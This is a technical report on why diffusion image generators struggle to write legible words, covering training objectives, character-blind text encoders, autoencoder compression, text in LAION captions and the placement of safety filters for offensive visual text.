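# How diffusion image models learn to write legible words, and what this means for safety

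## How a prompt becomes an image, and why letters are difficult

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. Users often ask for writing in the picture, such as on a shop sign, a poster or a book cover. Readable words in a generated or photographed image are called visual text.

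Early diffusion models drew text badly. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) notes that the developers of DALL·E 2 admitted it struggled with coherent text, and that Stable Diffusion's release notes listed legible text as something the model could not produce. Later models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX write much better. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) showed that these models also write slurs and insults when a prompt contains them.

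### Training on noise

The standard training recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take an image x_0 from the training set. Draw a step number t at random between 1 and T (Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000), and draw a field of random Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the image. Then mix the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t follows a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. In the 2020 paper's schedule, the image is multiplied by about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, leaving almost only noise by the end. A neural network receives the mixture and the step number and has to output the noise.

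Ho and colleagues trained without captions. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, gave the network a description of the image as well, and the quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss, became

E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

ε is the true noise, and ε_θ(x_t, t, y) is the network's estimate of it, computed from the noisy image x_t, the step t and the encoded caption y. θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared errors over all positions in the image, and E is the average over images, captions, steps and draws of noise.

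This formula has no term for spelling. A caption lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps the network tell picture from noise. At a late step, when the picture has nearly vanished, a caption that mentions a sign with the word "open" narrows down what the hidden strokes can be. If the caption mentions only a shop front, it doesn't help with the strokes, so nothing trains the network to connect words in the caption with letters in the image.

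Some newer models train by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each mixture lies on a straight line between image and noise, and the network predicts the difference between the two. The loss is still a squared error summed over positions, so what follows about letters applies to this version too.

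To generate an image, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise x_T and repeats one calculation for t = T down to 1:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, y)) / √α_t + σ_t · z

β_t is the share of noise that belongs to step t, α_t is 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of all α up to t. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t, at every step except the last. Ho and colleagues needed 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues take 40, and Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyReels-Text*, a system for editing the lettering of posters, trained a version that takes eight. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can yield a correctly spelled sign on one run and a misspelled one on the next. Liu and colleagues therefore drew four images per prompt in their tests.

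### How the words reach the picture

The caption or prompt first goes through a text encoder, a network that turns it into a list of vectors. Diffusion models usually use an encoder that was already trained for another purpose. Common choices are CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and T5, a language model. Most encoders split the prompt into tokens, units that are often whole words.

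The vectors enter the diffusion network through its attention layers. Rombach and colleagues describe the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the half-finished image supplies a query, a row of Q. Each token supplies a key, a row of K, and a value, a row of V. Learned matrices produce the queries from the image's current representation and the keys and values from the prompt's, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ scores how well every position matches every token, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The position receives the weighted average of the values. If the region where a sign is forming gives most of its weight to the token for "restaurant", it receives mostly the information the encoder has put into that token's value.

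Architectures differ in how they combine the prompt with the image. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) explains that in ordinary cross-attention, every layer receives the same unchanged output of the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint attention, in which image and prompt vectors pass through the layers together and each layer modifies both.

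### Scoring a misspelled word

Researchers usually evaluate the text in generated images with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. They compare its output with the words requested in the prompt. For example, a sign might read "restaraunt" when the requested word was "restaurant".

Exact match is the share of images whose text is identical to the requested text, so this image scores 0. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Here it is 2, because the "u" in "restaurant" must be deleted and another inserted after the second "a". Dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Many papers call this similarity "normalised edit distance", although a higher value means a better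 result.

Staniszewski and colleagues use another score, an F1 value that combines the share of drawn characters that belong to the requested word with the share of requested characters that appear. The score doesn't depend on letter order, so "restaraunt" would get a perfect 1 if the requested word were "restaurant".

A single error can therefore score 0, 0.8 or 1, depending on the measure, even though a person reads the sign without trouble. Papers also differ on smaller conventions, such as capitalisation. Liu and colleagues ignore it because real signs are often in capitals, while *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts a wrong capital as an error. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable unless the papers used the same software and rules.

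The OCR software also makes mistakes. It can read "rn" as "m", which lowers the score of a correct image. It can also raise the score of an incorrect one. Staniszewski and colleagues found that OCR models with a general understanding of images tend to guess words from the scene even when the words are not there, so they chose a simpler program.

### Why letters are difficult

The text encoder may pass on a word without its spelling. In a typical encoder, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the software replaces each token with an identification number and looks up a vector for that number in a table. The number contains no information about the token's letters. In T5, 87 per cent of the most common English words (the top 1 per cent by frequency) are single tokens, so the encoder receives most of the everyday vocabulary of signs and posters without its spelling. Liu and colleagues call such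 an encoder character-blind, and in 2022 the encoders of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen were all character-blind. A character-aware encoder receives individual characters or bytes instead, which makes its input longer. Their experiments allowed 256 bytes for a prompt, compared with 64 tokens for T5.

Character-blind encoders can pick up some spelling indirectly from the text they train on, though how much has to be measured. The diffusion network could also learn from captioned images what each token looks like when written out. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is inefficient, because the network would need separate examples for every token.

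Letters also carry little weight in the loss. As a rule of thumb, Yu and colleagues say text typically occupies under 10 per cent of an image. If errors are equally large everywhere, text covering 10 per cent of the image contributes 10 per cent of the loss, so improving skies and walls reduces the loss more. A wrong letter adds even less to the loss, because most of its strokes may be right. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "orange" turning into "orango". The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel error, changes by less than half a decibel, while the text similarity drops by 16.7 per cent.

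Several teams therefore give more weight to errors in text during training. Yu and colleagues multiply the loss inside text regions by six, which raises text's share of the loss in the example above from 10 to 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues multiply it by 1.2, which raises the share to about 12 per cent. *UniGlyph* (2025) describes a related method that converts the network's prediction back into pixels and adds a separate error term for the letters. The gap between the two factors suggests that developers have not settled how much of the difficulty comes from text's small share of the loss, though the factors may also differ because one system edits existing posters and the other composes whole images.

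Compression is the remaining obstacle. Running diffusion on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks the image to a coarse grid and the other restores it. Diffusion then runs on the grid, and the second network turns the result into pixels. With 8-fold compression along each side, which Zhang and colleagues still describe as widely adopted, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each cell holds a short list of numbers, called channels. The autoencoders of FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image have 16 channels, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). A letter 16 pixels high is only two cells high, and the few cells it covers must encode every stroke. Rombach and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoder could become a bottleneck for tasks that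 need pixel-level accuracy.

Wu and colleagues measured this loss without any prompt or diffusion. They took 6,000 photographs and documents containing 76,126 words that an OCR model could read correctly, compressed and restored each image, and ran the OCR model again. At 1,024 pixels and 8-fold compression, it could still read 31 per cent of the words in the smallest size class with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL, 75 per cent with that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 84 per cent with that of FLUX.1. Resizing the images to 1,024 pixels and back without using an autoencoder left 95 per cent readable. Much of the improvement in small print between these models may therefore come from better autoencoders rather than better spelling.

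Developers have a strong incentive to compress further because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of cells. Going from 8-fold to 16-fold compression divides that computation by 16. Zhang and colleagues tested how further compression affects dense print, using about 3,000 crops from books, newspapers, slides and other documents in English and Chinese. The English letters are roughly 10 pixels high. The table shows some of their results; the fourth column is the number of channels divided by the square of the compression factor.

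| Autoencoder | Compression | Channels | Numbers kept per pixel | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 8-fold | 16 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Wan2.1 | 8-fold | 16 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Cosmos-0.1 | 16-fold | 16 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 16-fold | 32 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 16-fold | 128 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 16-fold | 128 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| DC-AE | 32-fold | 32 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
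| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 32-fold | 192 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

The compression factor alone explains little. The number of values kept per pixel seems to matter more, and the best 16-fold models keep twice as many as the 8-fold ones. Training matters too, as indicated by the gap between FLUX.1 and Wan2.1, which keep the same number of values per pixel. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap comes from training images. Zhang and colleagues credit the success of their 32-fold model to documents and rendered text in its training set, but they compare finished products that differ in many respects. Wu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a smaller scale. Moving from 16-fold to 8-fold compression raised the share of readable words from 3.0 to 26.0 per cent, and adding 230,000 text-rich images to the 8-fold autoencoder's training set raised it to 27.5 per cent.

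The Qwen figures come from the developers' own benchmark, and the problem remains in any case. *GlyphPrinter* (2026), a method for accurate lettering, still lists very small characters as a weakness and attributes this to the autoencoder.

### Generators that are not diffusion models

Autoregressive image generators work more like language models. They compress an image into a sequence of discrete tokens from a fixed codebook and predict these one after another or, in the model Infinity, one resolution after another. *InsightTok* (2026) measures this compression in bits per pixel, which is the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size, divided by the number of pixels. A codebook of 16,384 entries gives 14 bits per token, and if each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, this comes to about 0.05 bits per pixel. Compression this heavy damages small print. In the 1,024-pixel test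 by Wu and colleagues, the best discrete autoencoder preserved 35 per cent of the smallest words, compared with 84 per cent for FLUX.1.

Hybrid systems combine the two approaches. In the system of Chen and colleagues, a language model first generates a plan that lists boxes and the words that belong in each. A diffusion network then draws the image from the language model's internal vectors. Because the language model generates the wording as well as the positions, the image may contain words that the user never typed.

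Companies often do not disclose which design their closed commercial services use. Findings about diffusion models, especially those about particular layers or encoders, may therefore not apply to those services and need to be tested on them separately.

### Where a safety check can sit

Developers can intervene in the training data, at the prompt, inside the model or on the finished image, and they have different information at each point.

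Before training, developers can remove images and captions. At that stage they can examine both the pictures and the words, but they don't have a user's request and can't know which harmless items someone will later combine. Deleting offensive words is also weak protection against a model that can spell, since it may be able to write words that were never in its training set.

A prompt filter accepts or rejects a request by its wording alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that the same words can be harmless in one picture and offensive in another. "Yellow fever" on a hospital wall names a disease, but next to people of certain ethnic groups it can suggest a sexual preference. The filter has no access to the picture, and in a hybrid system it also runs before the planner has chosen the words for the image. A developer could in principle add a second check of the plan.

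Changing the model itself, for example by retraining the text encoder so that it no longer passes on certain insults, has the clear advantage that the change is stored in the weights and is included in every copy of them. Prompt filters and image filters, by contrast, can be switched off by anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. But a change to the model affects words in general, with no finished picture to judge by, and it can damage harmless writing as well as offensive writing.

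An image filter examines the result before the user receives it. This is the only stage at which the picture and its visual text are present together, but the filter may not use both. Some filters are classifiers trained on nudity and violence, and are not designed to read text. Others use OCR to extract the words and pass them to a program that detects abusive language, without the picture. These filters are also less reliable when the spelling is imperfect, because OCR handles it poorly. Kumar and colleagues show images containing insults that a human reader recognises at once, but whose extracted text the detector rated as almost certainly harmless.

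## Surveys of training data: how often images contain words and captions repeat them

LAION is an organisation that publishes collections of captioned images from the web. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) described a collection of 413 million pairs of image and caption. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) described one of 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English captions. Researchers call the English part LAION-2B, and the Stable Diffusion project trained its models on subsets of it.

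LAION collected its images and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are alt-text, the description that a web author attaches to an image in case it fails to load. Screen readers also read alt-text aloud to people with impaired vision, and search engines use it to index pages. Web authors often copy the words in the picture, since the most useful description of a book cover, for example, is usually its title. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bag with a printed slogan and the caption "Flute is my super power Tote Bag".

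### What a caption can teach about writing

This caption quotes the slogan, so it lowers the loss when noise hides the print, and training strengthens the connection between "flute" and how the word looks in print.

Thousands of slogans would fit the caption "canvas bag with a slogan". The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their probability-weighted average, which is a grey smear. From image-caption pairs like this, the network can learn that bags have print on them and what print generally looks like, but not which letters make up a word.

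Words in an image that are unrelated to its caption don't help either. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found text like this, such as the name of a website, in about a tenth of the pairs they examined. These pairs may even train a network to add lettering that the prompt doesn't ask for.

In the flute caption, the words "Tote Bag" describe the object and don't appear on it, but no quotation marks separate them from the slogan. The network has to learn from many examples which caption words belong in the picture.

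### Four counts of the same family of datasets

A training caption that contains words visible in its image is a case of caption repetition. Lin and colleagues call it a "parrot caption".

In 2022 Liu and colleagues inspected a random sample of 100 images from LAION-400M, the dataset they trained their generators on. About 71 per cent contained text, and "around 60%" showed some correspondence between the caption and the visual text. They don't make clear whether the 60 per cent refers to all 100 images or only to those with text. In the second case, it would mean about 43 images.

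Lin and colleagues ran OCR software on 1.985 billion images from LAION-2B and found text in 54.6 per cent of them. They then looked for words that occurred in both the recognised text and the caption. At least one word matched in 663.6 million images, or 61 per cent of the images with text and 33 per cent of all images. The test is generous because a shared "the" or "2017" counts as a match. But the OCR software also misses words, especially in images with more than 100 words, which make up about 2 per cent of the dataset.

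Their paper also gives an easily misread figure of about 30 per cent, which is the share of all caption words that appear in the image if near matches count. Counting only exact matches gives 15 per cent. In the introduction, the figure for captions with at least one word that appears in the image is over 90 per cent, which is inconsistent with the paper's table.

Maini and colleagues sorted 500 image-caption pairs by hand. In 46.7 per cent of them, the picture matched the caption and contained no text. In another 9.8 per cent, the picture matched but contained unrelated text. Both the picture and its text matched the caption in 19.1 per cent, and only the text did in 20.7 per cent, as on many book covers. The remaining 3.7 per cent were mislabelled.

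Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, sampled 1,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, using only images at least 512 pixels high and wide. In 25.2 per cent of the pairs, the image contained text and the caption correctly matched it.

| Study | Pairs | Images with text | Caption matches text | 95% range from sampling | What counts as a match |
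|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 100 | 71% | 60% (or 43%) | 50–69% (or 34–53%) | Some correspondence |
| Lin and colleagues | 1.985 billion | 54.6% | 33.4% | Negligible | At least one identical word |
| Maini and colleagues | 500 | about 50% | 39.8% | 36–44% | Text relates to the caption |
| Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000 | – | 25.2% | 23–28% | Caption correctly matches the text |

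If the 60 per cent refers only to images with text, three of the counts agree fairly well, at between 33 and 43 per cent of all pairs. If it refers to all images, the figure from the sample of 100 is higher than the other studies' figures by more than sampling error alone can explain. The sample's figure for images with text, 71 per cent, is also too high for sampling error alone to explain, since the range allowing for that error is 61 to 79 per cent. People may notice faint watermarks that OCR software misses, but Maini and colleagues also sorted their sample by eye and found text in only about half.

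The 25 per cent figure is the lowest partly because it uses the strictest definition. A caption that shares one word with a crowded poster passes Lin and colleagues' test but may not match the poster's text correctly. The size filter may also contribute, for example if book covers and product pictures are more common among small images. Together, the surveys suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of LAION pairs could help a model learn to write words, with the lower end for captions that reproduce the text well.

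### Unsafe pairs in the 1,000-pair sample

Liu, Lai and colleagues also checked their 1,000 pairs against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged 1.4 per cent of the captions and 2.6 per cent of the images unsafe. A further category, which this report calls combined harm, made up 1.6 per cent of the sample. In these pairs, the picture and the visual text were each harmless alone but harmful together.

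That is 16 pairs, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.0 to 2.6 per cent. This overlaps with the ranges for the captions (0.8 to 2.3 per cent) and the images (1.8 to 3.8 per cent), so we can't tell from this sample which problem is most common.

These shares also cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset, because the sample includes only images that are at least 512 pixels in both dimensions. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, 67 million of the 413 million images in LAION-400M, or 16 per cent, are that large. If the sample is representative of those 67 million, they include between 0.7 and 1.7 million pairs with combined harm. The other 346 million images may come from different kinds of web page. The same filter would select about 21 per cent of LAION-2B, or 488 million of 2.3 billion images by LAION's count.

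Liu, Lai and colleagues suggest that unsafe output builds on the unsafe pairs in the training data. They also concede that images and words would still combine harmfully if the data contained no such pairs. This second point seems more important, because a generator can combine scenes and words that never appeared together in training.

### How CLIP favours captions that repeat words

LAION did not keep every image with alt-text. It used CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, to discard pairs that seemed not to belong together. CLIP turns an image i into a vector f(i) and a caption t into a vector g(t). The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

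s = f(i) · g(t) / (‖f(i)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

For LAION-400M, Schuhmann and colleagues dropped all pairs that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. For LAION-5B, they lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. This filter removed about 90 per cent of 50 billion candidate pairs.

But CLIP can read, and a printed word that also occurs in the caption raises the score. Lin and colleagues showed this by painting over text in LAION-2B images and scoring the pairs again. Images with text had an average score of 0.336, and painting over only the words that the caption repeated lowered it to 0.299. As a control, the team painted over the areas of each image where repeated words appeared in other images. The score stayed at 0.334, so damage to the picture explains very little of the drop.

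A drop of 0.037 is large on this scale, because images without text averaged 0.322, only 0.042 above the threshold. But the average pair would still have passed without its repeated words. The filter probably admitted some pairs because of their text, while many others would have qualified on the picture alone. Sometimes the score rose when the text was removed, for instance when a watermark had nothing to do with the caption.

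All these images had already passed the filter. Comparing them with the roughly 45 billion pairs that LAION discarded would directly test whether CLIP favours captions that repeat the words in an image. Lin and colleagues make a less direct comparison with Conceptual 12M, whose developers selected web images using fixed rules and no CLIP scores. Text appears in 37 per cent of its images, and 6 per cent of its caption words occur in the image, compared with 15 per cent in LAION-2B. This difference is consistent with CLIP favouring repetition, although the fixed rules may have excluded text-heavy pairs for other reasons.

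*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how developers use an existing CLIP model to filter the training pairs for new CLIP models. If the existing model gives higher scores to pairs whose captions repeat words in the image, the new model trains on more of them and may score them higher still. OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B, does respond more strongly to printed words than OpenAI's original CLIP. On plain images of single words, its average score for the matching word was 0.37, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's model.

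A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered image-text pairs from the web still scored 0.34 on the same test. So alt-text on the web must already often repeat the words in images, and CLIP filtering most likely adds to this repetition.

### Retraining CLIP with and without repetition

Lin and colleagues tested how such captions affect a model by training new CLIP models on selected subsets of LAION-2B. Each subset held 3 million image-caption pairs, and the training settings were the same throughout. They then tested the models, without further training, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the results for one network design, ResNet-50.

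| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text | 22.8% |
| All with text | 7.1% |
| All with text, no caption word repeated | 19.3% |
| All with text, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% |
| All with text, every caption word repeated | 1.2% |

Text in the image does little harm by itself, since the subset whose captions don't repeat the text comes close to the random selection in accuracy. Accuracy falls sharply when captions repeat the text, presumably because the model can then match image and caption by reading, without recognising objects. A second network design and subsets of 12 million pairs gave the same pattern. On Conceptual 12M, images with text reduced accuracy only from 20.5 to 16.1 per cent.

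The experiments also show that CLIP scores are a poor measure of a pair's value. In one series, Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how far the score fell when they painted over the repeated words. The group with the largest falls had the highest average score before painting, 0.38, but the model trained on this group performed worst, with an accuracy of 0.5 per cent.

The team then trained BLIP, a model that can describe images and answer questions about them, and tested it on reading tasks. After training on images whose captions repeated none of their text, it correctly answered 14.0 per cent of the questions in TextVQA, a test about words in photographs. When the captions repeated at least 30 per cent of their words, it reached 19.3 per cent. All the images in both subsets contained text, so the presence of text alone doesn't explain the difference. The kind of text could still explain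 part of it, because Lin and colleagues also found that captions are more likely to repeat large words than small ones.

More repetition did not keep improving the results. When every caption word repeated a word in the image, accuracy on TextVQA was 18.5 per cent, and the CLIP models became no better at matching printed words as the share of repeated words rose. Lin and colleagues suspect that this is because captions with a high share of repeated words tend to be short.

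This is the closest thing in the surveys to an experiment on caption repetition, but it concerns how models read words. CLIP and BLIP take in a finished image and don't have to produce letter shapes, so the results can't show how much the same image-caption pairs improve a generator's writing.

### Filters that remove text-bearing images

Developers of recognition models have good reason to remove these pairs. The bluntest method is to discard every image in which OCR finds text. Lin and colleagues did this with LAION-2B and kept 107 million pairs after further filtering for quality and duplicates. A CLIP model trained on them scored only 0.16 on the test with printed words. It reached 52.6 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 63.3 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on about four times as many pairs.

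A more selective method, Text-Match, deletes a pair only if the text recognised in the image and the caption share at least five consecutive characters. Maini and colleagues object that this discards useful pictures. A photograph of a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label and the caption "vintage wine" would be lost, although it also shows what a wine bottle looks like.

Their own filter, T-MARS, first locates text without reading it, which takes about a tenth of the computation that reading it would. It fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and CLIP scores the altered image against the original caption. T-MARS then discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs, and training uses the original images from the rest. In the hand-sorted sample of 500, it removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched the caption. It kept 46 of the 96 pairs in which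 both the text and the picture matched, whereas Text-Match kept 21. But it also removed 76 of 234 pairs that had a matching picture and no text.

This filtering improved recognition. With a pool of 64 million LAION pairs and equal computation, a ResNet-50 reached 26.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without further filtering, 29.1 per cent with Text-Match and 32.5 per cent with T-MARS. In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues added different kinds of pairs to a base of 180,000 pairs and measured the change in accuracy. Pairs whose captions matched only the text in the image lowered accuracy as much as mislabelled pairs did, while text on an otherwise useful picture made almost no difference.

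These pairs may be valuable for training a generator. A book cover captioned with its title does little to help a model recognise objects, but it shows unusually clearly how words look in print. A developer who trains a generator on data filtered for recognition may therefore unintentionally exclude many of the best examples for learning to write. None of these experiments trained a generator, so the size of this effect is unknown.

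### Newer datasets

The LAION counts describe web captions from the early 2020s. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after researchers discovered links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION says the new version still has 5.5 billion image-caption pairs, so the shares of images that contain words and captions that repeat them have probably changed little. In a larger change, developers now often replace web captions with descriptions written by a model, a practice called recaptioning.

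Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, did both filtering and recaptioning. They started with 39 million images from Re-LAION-5B, each at least 1,024 pixels on both sides, and measured how much of each image was covered by text:

OCR score = Σ A(p) · C(p) / S²

A(p) is the area of a detected text region p in pixels, C(p) is the software's confidence in the detection, and S is the side length of the square image. A sign that fills 5 per cent of an image and is detected with 0.9 confidence gives a score of 0.045. Merchant and colleagues kept images with very low or very high scores and dropped those between roughly 0.1 and 0.6, which mostly contained scribbles or print too small for the captioning model and for autoencoders. Most of the dataset had very low scores. This is consistent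 with the finding that about half of LAION images contain text, because the score depends on area and a small sign adds little to it.

After further filters for brightness and visual quality, 19 million images remained. A model then described each in four sentences, covering the subject, the setting, the aesthetics and the camera perspective. Its instructions don't include transcribing words in the image. A poster whose alt-text was its title may therefore end up with a caption that mentions only "a poster with large lettering". An image model trained on that pair would see clear text but couldn't learn from the caption which words it shows.

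Audits of newer data have mostly measured other things. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) used OCR to look for personal data in the images of CommonPool, a large web-scraped dataset. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) examined up to a million captions from each of several recaptioned datasets, measuring, for example, how many begin with a phrase such as "The image shows". Its diagnostics use only the captions, so they can detect monotonous wording but not whether a caption repeats words in its image. The LAION percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to models trained mainly on recaptioned images.

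### From counts to causes

Counting the captions that repeat words in their images can show that a dataset has examples of writing, but not that a model learned to write from them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of a dataset with hundreds of millions of such captions and still couldn't write legibly, so caption repetition on this scale was evidently not enough by itself.

Developers commonly crop a square from the middle of each training image, which can cut off words that the caption still contains. Liu and colleagues avoided this in 2022 for most of their images by padding them with black borders, but their generators worked at only 64 by 64 pixels, too few for small print. Lin and colleagues found that a small number of caption words are very frequent and most are rare, so a network that has to learn each word's appearance separately would have many examples of some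 words and almost none of others.

To separate the effect of the captions from other factors, researchers have to train generators that differ in only one respect. They can change the captions and keep the model the same, or use different text encoders with the same image-caption pairs. Liu and colleagues took the second approach and trained all their generators on the same LAION images.

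## Training experiments on the text encoder: does the model know how words are spelled?

T5-XXL, the largest model in the T5 family, became a common text encoder because it improved images in general. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced Imagen, reports that enlarging the text encoder improved images more than enlarging the diffusion network did. Human raters also preferred images made with T5-XXL to those made with CLIP in all 11 categories of the DrawBench test.

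But T5-XXL is character-blind, and Liu and colleagues suspected this was a major cause of misspelled signs. In 2022 they tested text encoders on spelling without images and then trained image generators that differed only in the encoder.

### Spelling without images

In WikiSpell, the text-only test, a model receives a word and must output it with spaces between its letters, so "sign" should become "s i g n". Liu and colleagues took the words from Wiktionary and sorted them into five groups by how often they occur in a large collection of web text. The most common group is the top 1 per cent of words, and the rarest is the bottom half, which includes words that never occur in the collection. The test uses 1,000 words from each group.

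T5 has an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which generates text from those vectors. Image generators use only the encoder, so Liu and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained the decoder on 10,000 words that were not in the test. If the decoder then spells new words correctly, the encoder's vectors most likely contain information about their letters.

The team gave the same test to ByT5, a character-aware relative of T5 that receives text as bytes (one per letter in ordinary English), and to PaLM, a much larger character-blind language model. PaLM received 20 solved examples in its prompt and no further training. The table shows the percentage of English words each model spelled correctly.

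| Model | What was trained | Commonest 1% | 10–20% group | Rarest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Decoder | 14 | 35 | 29 |
| T5-XL | Decoder | 50 | 73 | 64 |
| T5-XXL | Decoder | 66 | 73 | 65 |
| T5-XXL | Whole model | 68 | 91 | 90 |
| ByT5-Base | Decoder | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| ByT5-XXL | Decoder | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| PaLM 8B | Nothing | 84 | 70 | 69 |
| PaLM 62B | Nothing | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| PaLM 540B | Nothing | 100 | 99 | 99 |

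ByT5-Base has 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) and T5-XXL has 11 billion, yet the smaller model spells far better.

Frequent words are often the hardest for T5 to spell, although language models usually do best on them. This is because most frequent words are single tokens. A rarer word usually splits into several shorter tokens that also occur in other words, so the decoder can learn a token's letters from one word and use them in another. With a frozen encoder, T5-XL correctly spells 64 per cent of the rarest words but only 50 per cent of the most common. T5-XXL does about equally well on both.

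The gap between rare and common words is much clearer when training also changes the encoder. T5-XXL's score then rises from 65 to 90 per cent on the rarest words, but only from 66 to 68 per cent on the most common. The test words don't occur in the training set, so if a test word is a single token, no training example contains that token and the model can't learn its letters during training.

The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model shows the opposite pattern. It correctly spells 84 per cent of the most common words and 62 to 71 per cent of those in the other groups. A model can therefore learn to spell many common words from text alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could learn this from pronunciation guides in dictionaries, alphabetical lists, typing errors, and words written with dashes between the letters, but they didn't test these explanations.

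"Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering" calls near-perfect spelling by a character-blind model the "spelling miracle" and says it requires more than 100 billion parameters. That threshold depends on what counts as near-perfect, since PaLM with 62 billion parameters already spells 97 to 99 per cent of English words correctly. It is also imprecise, because the paper tested no PaLM model between 62 and 540 billion parameters. The ability is weaker outside English. The largest PaLM model averaged 92 per cent over seven languages and scored only 63 per cent in Thai, while ByT5-XXL averaged 99 per cent.

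### The same images with different encoders

Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators on LAION-400M. Two used the character-blind encoders T5-XL and T5-XXL, and two used the character-aware encoders ByT5-XL and ByT5-XXL. The fifth combined the vectors of T5-XXL with those of ByT5-Small, which made the encoder only 4.8 per cent larger. All five trained for 500,000 steps with their encoders frozen.

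To measure spelling, the team built a benchmark called DrawText. Its first part has 500 prompts of the form "A sign with the word 'stomach' written on it." The words come from the five WikiSpell frequency groups, 100 from each. Each generator produced four images per prompt, 2,000 in total, and OCR software checked them for an exact match with the requested word.

The character-aware generators scored more than 25 percentage points higher than the T5 generators on the most common words and more than 30 points higher on the rarest.

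The paper's conclusion gives different figures, a rise from 75 to 94 per cent on common words and from 47 to 83 per cent on rare ones. It doesn't name the baseline, but the 19-point gain on common words is too small to be the gain over the T5 generators. The figures fit the comparison with Imagen-AR, a version of Imagen that Liu and colleagues trained further on uncropped images. They report that the character-aware models beat Imagen-AR by more than 15 points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. Imagen-AR also uses T5-XXL, but it was trained for 6.6 times as long as the new generators and partly on other data, so only the larger gain over the T5 generators comes from a controlled comparison.

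These differences are too large to come from chance in the choice of words. Even if the four images of each word were always all right or all wrong, sampling error in a comparison based on 100 words would be about 10 to 12 points. The team trained only one generator per encoder, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. But all three character-aware generators did better than both T5 generators, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

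Encoder size doesn't explain the gain either. ByT5-XL's encoder has 2.6 billion parameters, 43 per cent fewer than T5-XXL's 4.6 billion, yet the generator that uses it spelled much better.

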